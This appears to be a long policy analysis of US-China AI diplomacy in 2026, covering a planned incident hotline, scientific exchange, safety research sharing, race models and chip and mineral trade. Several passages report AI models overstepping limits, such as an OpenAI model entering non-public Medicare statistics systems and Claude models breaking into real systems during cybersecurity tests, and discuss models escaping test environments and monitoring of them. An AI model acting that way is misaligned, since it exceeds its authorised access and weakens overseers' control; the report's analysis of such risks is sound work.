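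MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. This made the Lima statement easy to reach, but also makes it a poor precedent for slowing AI development. A government has little to gain by letting a machine decide on nuclear war, but it may gain a great deal by racing while its rival holds back.

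### Beijing and Washington, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as the turning point for official talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, confirmed that the presidents had agreed on an "intergovernmental dialogue". Neither Bessent nor Guo gave an agenda.

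Officials' statements do not support reports by some news aggregators that the presidents signed an AI pact in Beijing. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* describes the May result as an agreement to launch talks. Shortly before the new dialogue, Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

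Both governments set out positions before the talks began. In a post that analysts widely read as Beijing's terms, the state broadcaster China Central Television called for the talks to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and for the United States to show that any rules would also bind its own companies. Washington suggested that laboratories in both countries could "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks by AI. Both proposals appear in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, and the official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contains only one sentence on AI.

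Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next exchange by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes the same dialogue, month and channel, but refers to artificial intelligence throughout.

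The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement is mostly harmless, but it leaves the scope of the channel a little unclear, since the term could suggest that the channel covers only the most capable systems.

The two governments also had different subjects in mind. Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that people can't control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations at the centre of global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xi told Trump that the countries should jointly prevent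 misuse of AI and not put up barriers against each other, as Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026) reports. The remark about barriers was probably aimed at American chip controls.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and create a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary mentioned neither.

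### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would restrict, who would negotiate them or when, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

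Bessent was more specific that day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he put it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They differ substantially, because the first would cover a single drone choosing a target and the second probably would not.

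Beijing's account differs again. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is broader than either of Bessent's versions, but it doesn't mention weapons, and it describes what Xi called for rather than what the two men agreed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, so that understanding has weaker support than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

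Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved", since even an officer who approves a machine's list of 50 targets in a minute is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He added that China's military wants AI partly in order to decide faster than its enemies, which is also a reason to keep human review short.

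China's foreign ministry said the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the ministry gave no details or timeline.

### Whether the November session took place

Both governments had promised to hold a session of the dialogue by the end of November. The only report of a date comes from Taiwan, where UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the session through their existing trade consultations. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place, and no result is public.

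The Shenzhen summit may have served as the promised exchange, since The Korea Times had expected the November date to refer to it. But five days after the presidents met, the Chinese news organisation Caixin still described the next dialogue as due in November, in its introduction to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026). The officials may have met without publicity, or the session may have been delayed.

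It is unclear how many times the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met. UDN treats the September talks in the United States, led by He and Bessent, as the first round, while Yeni Şafak describes the November talks as the first. By Yeni Şafak's count, the dialogue may never have formally met.

### How an incident channel works

The best-known model for such a channel is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range for years, and some had collided. Each government worried that a captain would mistake dangerous seamanship for the start of an attack.

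The agreement regulated how crews behaved near each other, without limiting the size of either fleet or where it could sail. Ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its vessels. The navies also agreed to tell each other about accidents, and their officers met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow regarded as its own. The agreement could help with accidents, but it did not resolve the dispute over whether the American ships had the right to be there.

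The governments have to settle the same practical questions for an AI channel. The right-hand column lists what a workable channel would probably need. So far, the governments have announced only that "serious" incidents would qualify.

| Question | Incidents at Sea Agreement | What an AI channel would need |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | A collision, damage or other incident between the two forces, or a planned activity that endangers ships or aircraft | A list of reportable events, such as a model leaving its test environment and entering systems in the other country |
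| Who sends it? | Each navy, through the other country's naval attaché in its own capital | An office on duty at all hours, which companies must alert first |
| What does it contain? | The facts of the incident; for planned activities, usually three to five days' notice | The model, the time, the systems affected, whether the model has stopped, and technical traces that the other side can check |
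| What follows? | Discussion at the annual meeting | A reply, a call between technicians, proof that the model is contained, and a later review |

In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found the same gaps in mid-November and added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or how a government should respond to a warning.

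A message might be about an accident like several that happened in 2026. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a reporting service for Australia's Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. Another OpenAI incident involved a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

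If the OpenAI model had entered a Chinese ministry's statistics service instead, Chinese security staff would have seen a skilled intruder working from American computers, as they would in an American intelligence operation. From a warning, they could have learned that a company had lost control of a test, which systems the model had accessed and when the company had shut it down. Chinese technicians could then have compared those details with their own records before anyone decided how to respond.

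The first delay in reporting an accident would come from the company, because the government has to learn of the accident before it can report it. The second would come from government officials, who will be tempted to wait until they are sure the other side has noticed, because giving a warning means admitting a failure and may reveal what an unreleased model can do. A narrow, automatic duty to report would give them less room to hesitate.

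Chinese models raise a different difficulty because most leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report incidents involving its own models. But if a criminal in a third country uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does. Beijing also might not consider the incident its responsibility to report.

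A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military links appear to have improved since then. The two armed forces held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and met again later that month in Shanghai to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). CBS News reported that both governments also promised at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. The two militaries could use these links to warn each other about an AI accident that looked like a military attack, but most AI accidents will begin in a company.

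### What a warning can change

A channel's main benefit is to make a government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose that China detects a break-in from the United States and thinks it is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning for 80% of its accidents, and would falsely report 30% of its attacks as accidents. If China receives a warning, the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 27%, and if it receives none, the probability rises to 78%.

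These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why vague rules are dangerous. If American officials decide that an accident is too small to report and Chinese officials disagree, the silence will make the accident look more hostile than it would have without a channel. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries share neither criteria for when to give notice nor an idea of how to respond.

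The channel has little effect on the reward for being first, because a warning about an accident doesn't change the prize or the odds of winning it. The channel could even make racing slightly more attractive, because it is meant to reduce the risk of war, which is part of the shared cost c in the RAND model. If G, the gain from racing alone, is 1.2, cutting c from 2 to 1.5 means that a country must be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, up from 60%.

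This is a poor reason to do without a channel, because reducing the chance of accidental war is worthwhile whether or not the race slows down. A channel may also have the opposite effect, since leaders who regularly receive reports of AI systems escaping tests may conclude that loss of control is more likely than they had thought, which would raise the c they act on. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University, has said that the United States could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what it observes and how it is responding. She considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

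### Technical exchange or talks about pace

The two main American proposals for the dialogue disagree about whether officials should discuss the speed of AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander want them to leave it out. They would have specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing a short list of dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
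- errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure.

In the talks MacCarthy and Schonander propose, neither side would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Chip controls, open models and Chinese access to the best American models would stay off the agenda. They reject a more ambitious plan by Chris McGuire, the chip analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, to seek some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. They also think it too early for industry analyst Paul Triolo's plan to agree on red lines for cyber operations, model theft and military escalation, though red lines might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

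The failure of the Geneva talks supports their case, since trade and politics crowded out technical subjects there. The new dialogue could have the same problem, because Bessent and He are their countries' trade negotiators and the September AI discussion took place during trade talks. This gives the dialogue senior officials' attention, but either side could withhold progress on AI safety, tariffs or chip sales to gain something on one of the others.

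The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in September that exchanging methods was not enough. What AI safety most needs, in its view, is time, which the two governments can help to create. Its report called on them to discuss "pacing the frontier", or deliberately moderating the speed of AI development, a phrase from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed. It proposed five results:

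1. A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns.
2. A shared definition of a genuine security threat from AI.
3. A working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control.
5. A statement by both presidents about the danger of losing control.

By December the governments had agreed to the first in principle and promised further meetings, though not about pace. They had not announced a definition, a commitment to publish research or a joint presidential statement on loss of control.

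The think tank believes that common interest can replace trust. An AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party probably fears a hurried American laboratory more than Chinese ones, which it thinks it can manage, so it should want to know how Washington plans to prevent an accident. A comment to ThePrint by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment partly supports this. He said the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. But even if China wants American companies to slow down, it may not be willing to slow its own.

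American officials had already rejected the idea. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken at face value, his objection is that China can't be trusted to pause, so evidence that it would should weaken the objection. The Center for American Progress allows for that reading, but also for a more pessimistic one in which Chinese cooperation would make no difference. Trump's belief that the winner takes everything fits the second reading better, because it gives the United States a reason to keep racing even if China stops.

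The two proposals differ partly because they were written at different times. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July, with Mythos in mind, and did not discuss the break-outs, which are central to the September report. Their plan is the more likely of the two to survive a change in political mood, and it could begin at once. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, suggested to EconoTimes a similar start with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even that. But by comparing test methods, each government would learn how careful the other is and very little about how fast it intends to go. If the real contest is a coordination game, intended speed matters more, and officials can't learn it without discussing pace.

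In an essay for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes a subject between the two. He argues that the governments, having already agreed to talk about risks, should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This overlaps with the checks Bessent wanted on the agenda, and it wouldn't require either country to limit how fast it develops AI. However, a release rule would not cover models that companies keep for their own use, and OpenAI's model entered the Australian system during an internal exercise.

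## Exchanges of students, scientists and safety research

American and Chinese scientists studied and worked together for decades before their governments held talks on AI. Such contacts could weaken the incentive to race. Shared evidence of danger, such as a well-documented case of a model escaping its test environment, can raise both sides' estimates of c, the harm that a race does to everyone. People who know their counterparts can better judge whether the other country's promises of restraint are sincere. Shared safety methods let a laboratory control its models with less loss of speed.

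The same contacts can also show each side how far the other has got, or help the weaker one catch up. Whether exchange calms a race or speeds it up therefore depends heavily on what people tell each other.

### Visas, travel limits and the science agreement

The United States had 254,458 Chinese students in 2025–26, 4% fewer than a year earlier, according to Childs (2026), in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*. That figure includes 61,545 graduates in Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work in the country after their degrees. The total peaked at about 373,000 in 2019–20, according to 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026).

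Graduate students matter most for research, and their numbers have fallen less, from about 137,000 in 2019–20 to 114,000, according to 虎嗅网's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). According to another 虎嗅网 article, 23.3% of the Chinese students, or roughly 59,000 people, study mathematics or computing.

Several American rules discourage student and scientific exchanges with China. Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in 2020, restricts entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied or worked at institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian bodies and the armed forces. Applicants from Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology have since been refused visas. In May 2025 the State Department suspended student visa interviews, then resumed them with wider screening of applicants' social media, according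 to UA.News' *Number of new international students in the US falls by 18%*. Officials also look more closely at Chinese applicants in "critical fields".

In July 2026 the administration issued a rule limiting student stays to four years, which is shorter than many doctorates. A federal court blocked it on 14 September, before it took effect. People's Daily's *美国高校国际学生人数持续下降* (2026) notes that the limit would also have applied to visiting researchers on exchange visas. In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging colleges up to $100,000 for each foreign student they recommend for practical training. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports that many colleges say they can't afford the fee. Trump, however, had said in August 2025 that the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the present number.

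China restricts a smaller group of people who know much more. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, which relied on unnamed sources. Separate rules on exit bans for possible breaches of industrial and technological security took effect on 15 September. Later that month, Xi agreed in Washington to a dialogue on AI.

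Few Americans now study in China. More than 11,000 did in 2018–19, but by early 2024 the number had fallen below 1,000. By then Xi Jinping had invited 50,000 young Americans to visit or study over five years.

The two governments' research agreement has also become narrower. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, and later governments usually renewed it every five years. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December 2024 the governments revived it for five years from the date of the lapse, but only for basic research between government agencies. It now excludes critical and emerging technologies, which Washington defines to include AI, and has new rules on researchers' safety and on sharing data in both directions. Universities don't need the agreement to work with Chinese partners, so the main loss for AI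 safety is an official framework that government laboratories could have used.

University research has held up better. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, Americans have worked with Chinese researchers more often than with those of any other foreign country since 2017, although they write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. These figures stop before 2023, so they don't reflect the effects of recent restrictions.

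### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Track 2 dialogues are talks between experts who do not represent their governments. The best known on this subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, since October 2023.

The participants publish joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed that no AI system should:

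- copy or improve itself without human approval
- unduly increase its own power
- help people build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for developers to show that their systems were under control before deploying them.

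There is little evidence that officials acted on any of this. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing statement, 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Seventeen Chinese companies later signed safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Both sets of commitments resemble the scientists' proposals, but they are voluntary promises by companies. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had discussed military AI for about five years before Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Those discussions may have influenced the statement, but neither government appears to have credited the experts.

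A clearer success is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an evidence review chaired by Bengio. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in its interim edition of May 2024. It gave officials in both countries the same account of the dangers, though that does not mean it persuaded them. In 2026 American models broke into real companies' systems, which was uncomfortably close to what the Beijing statement had ruled out. The scientists who wrote that statement had no power to respond.

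### Safety research that rivals can share

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. Such research would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. As a first step, they want existing safety forums to admit Chinese experts. Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 without China.

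The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The locks made accidental war less likely, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

AI safety methods are often hard to separate from the technology itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The method began as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore assess four kinds of research by asking whether cooperation on each would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a partner a chance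 to cause harm.

| Area of research | Could it improve capabilities? | Could it expose secrets or allow sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Rarely, since most only confirm what a developer has already claimed | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Very little, since they write down what both sides know | Very little, though states may bend standards to suit their own companies |
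| Shared infrastructure | Yes, since general software and computing clusters also serve ordinary AI development | Partners may learn about national facilities, tamper with tools or misuse computers |
| Evaluations | Yes, if partners share ways of drawing out a model's full ability | Tests of cyber or weapons skills can involve state secrets; joint tests may need access to models |

They judge that verification methods and protocols are the easiest to share. These are expert judgements that are not based on measurements of past leaks. Two of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues.

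Their reasoning points to a problem with MacCarthy and Schonander's plan for officials to compare tests for cyberattack and weapons skills. These subjects are urgent but also among the most sensitive. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid may reveal how the grid is defended. The instructions that draw out a model's best performance can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and developers later built that instruction into some products.

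Officials could start with subjects that carry less risk. A shared definition of an AI incident would fill a gap in the warning channel that the two governments promised in September. Bucknall and colleagues also see less danger in comparing ways to test monitoring and control systems than in testing the models themselves. These systems are software that watches a model and stops it when it misbehaves. Common standards for protecting model weights would help both countries prevent theft by criminals, as long as neither describes its actual defences.

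### Leaks, espionage and lost talent

The main objection to exchange is that it spreads know-how as well as building goodwill. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there invented deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much larger models, and published it for everyone to use. The laboratory also gave China's AI industry experienced people, including the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the AI company 01.AI. Americans can reasonably see the laboratory as both a scientific success and help to a competitor.

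Espionage can transfer knowledge faster. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, according to a history cited in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). On present measurements, a leak that saved China that much time would erase the American lead in AI. Keeping students out would not have prevented the best-known recent case, however, because the accused already worked at Google. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer there, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms.

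Tight restrictions also have drawbacks. Most Chinese citizens who earn AI doctorates in the United States have historically stayed to work there, so turning students away can give China talent that would otherwise have stayed in America. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative pursued suspected economic espionage, including by academics. Several prosecutions of scientists collapsed, and the programme made many researchers wary of any link with China. Beijing worries more about people leaving. Its officials grew more alarmed when Meta bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, for $2 billion, and they later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

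In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a dangerous technology until it catches up. Leaked know-how that closes the gap could therefore bring a second reckless project into operation.

### When openness makes a race safer

Knowing a rival's strength can change how carefully a country behaves, even if nobody steals anything. In a model, Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, and found that such knowledge can increase risk. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the safety levels they choose in the model. Enmity is 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The capability range measures how much teams can differ in skill, in units where 1 is the advantage a team gains by abandoning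 all precautions.

| Enmity | Capability range | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but governments can't choose it because they know roughly what their own laboratories can do. They can choose only between the last two columns. There, openness increases risk between bitter enemies with a wide range of skill but reduces it between milder rivals with a narrow range.

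Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, each of two states chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and its performance k is its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. Suppose two equally capable states are equally careful, and one then lowers its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6, and to 88% if m is 20. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for both.

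In the paper's worked example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6, and more dangerous above it. Public knowledge has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap feel less pressure to race, because the laggard can't win and the leader doesn't need to hurry, but states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. If the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.45 then gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives 90%. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little by being careless, so the calming effect of a wide gap is stronger.

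Emery-Xu and colleagues find both patterns in history. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The Americans built as fast as they could, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' 4. Reliable information might have prevented this buildup. In October 1957, reliable information had the opposite effect. Sputnik showed Washington that the Soviets were ahead in a close contest, and the Americans launched their own satellite within four months. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

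The present AI contest looks more like the kind in which openness helps. Chinese companies match most American models within months, and a short lead has not yet given either country lasting control of anything. This could change if AI speeds up its own development so much that a few months' lead becomes decisive. Atomic bomb research went through a similar change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they had become much more secretive and willing to take risks.

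Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result using a measure of uncertainty, σ, that plays the same part as 1/m. Between equal rivals, a mutual pause becomes stable when the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 if σ is 0.1, but about 0.8 if σ is 0.2. They infer that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. A visiting scientist who reveals which approach works could therefore do harm without sharing any code.

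In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress because experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time remaining have since fallen quickly. The case for being open about capabilities is probably weaker now, and it will weaken further if AGI comes close.

### Separating danger from progress

The case for sharing evidence of danger is stronger than the case for sharing evidence of progress, because evidence of danger bears on the harm a race could do without revealing how close either side is to winning. But it may change behaviour less than scientists hope. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied the maximum risk across three groups. Unsafe choices depended on how the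 race was going, not on the level of risk or the players' own attitudes to it. Players risked only their winnings, so the experiment is an imperfect guide to how leaders would act when their whole country is under threat. It still suggests that a government that believes it is losing may ignore even good evidence of danger.

The two kinds of information are also hard to separate in practice. When Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of Mythos, it also revealed to every competitor that such a model was possible. Anthropic then gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. By July the programme had about 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The American government restricted the later Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. These decisions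 make sense for security, but they leave Chinese scientists relying on an American company's word for how dangerous its model is.

Studying how open-weight models fail reveals little about either country's secret progress, because anyone can download the models. MacCarthy and Schonander call the safety of these models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration, because users can remove the protections developers build in. Chinese and American researchers could test the same model, try to break its safeguards and publish the results together. They would learn less about the stronger systems that companies keep private, where loss of control would matter most.

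## Trading chips, minerals and market access for restraint

A government that thinks it is losing the race may ignore evidence of danger, but trade can give it something to gain by slowing down or something to lose by speeding up. The United States has the best AI chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in motors and missiles. Both governments already use these goods to pressure each other, but as of 5 December 2026, neither appears to have tied any trade term to a limit on AI development.

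### The truce and the two Boards

The current trade truce dates from October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. Earlier that month, China had greatly widened its export controls on rare earths. Under the deal, described in Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, China suspended the new controls and agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and delayed a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, unless it later extended the delay.

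The United States and China have come closest to exchanging minerals for technology in Busan, where Washington put off an export rule in the same deal that freed up rare earth exports. Washington later refused to negotiate its chip controls at the September 2026 summit, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026).

The truce now runs only to 10 January 2027. Bessent called the two-month extension a "compliance period" to test whether China buys the farm goods it promised to buy. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that in early November he urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and that Beijing complained about American sanctions on two Chinese companies over Cuban oil shipping. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and produced 91% of the refined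 output, so American manufacturers can't easily buy elsewhere if the truce ends.

In December 2024, after Biden tightened chip controls, China separately banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. It has now suspended the ban until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after China announced the suspension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

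Trump and Xi founded a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in May 2026, and both began work in September. The Board of Trade has recommended lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction. The American list includes toys and small appliances, and the Chinese list seafood, timber and medical devices. The Board of Investment discusses obstacles to investment. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reproduces, lists the new AI dialogue separately from the boards and does not make either depend on the other.

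| Term | Position on 5 December 2026 | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on AI chips | In force since 2022; the H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can license | Direct |
| American rule on rented computing | In force since 19 November | Direct |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 | Indirect, through electronics and weapons |
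| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | On hold until 27 January 2027 | Indirect, through chipmaking |
| Tariff truce | Runs to 10 January 2027 | None |
| Board of Trade | Lower tariffs recommended on $30 billion of goods each way | None |
| Board of Investment | Discussing investment in general | None so far |

### H200 sales and rented computing

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by having officials judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers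 receive, an outside US laboratory must test the chips, and buyers must screen their own customers. Washington also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States. These conditions protect American supply, security and revenue, but they don't limit the capability of the models that buyers may train.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Few of the chips reached China. In mid-May, Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that no deliveries had been made because Beijing had advised companies to hold back. Trump told reporters that China "chose not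 to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting China's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Three days later Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", which reflected the Chinese government's policy more than its companies' wishes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*, Chinese firms had placed orders early in the year and later told Nvidia that they couldn't go through with them.

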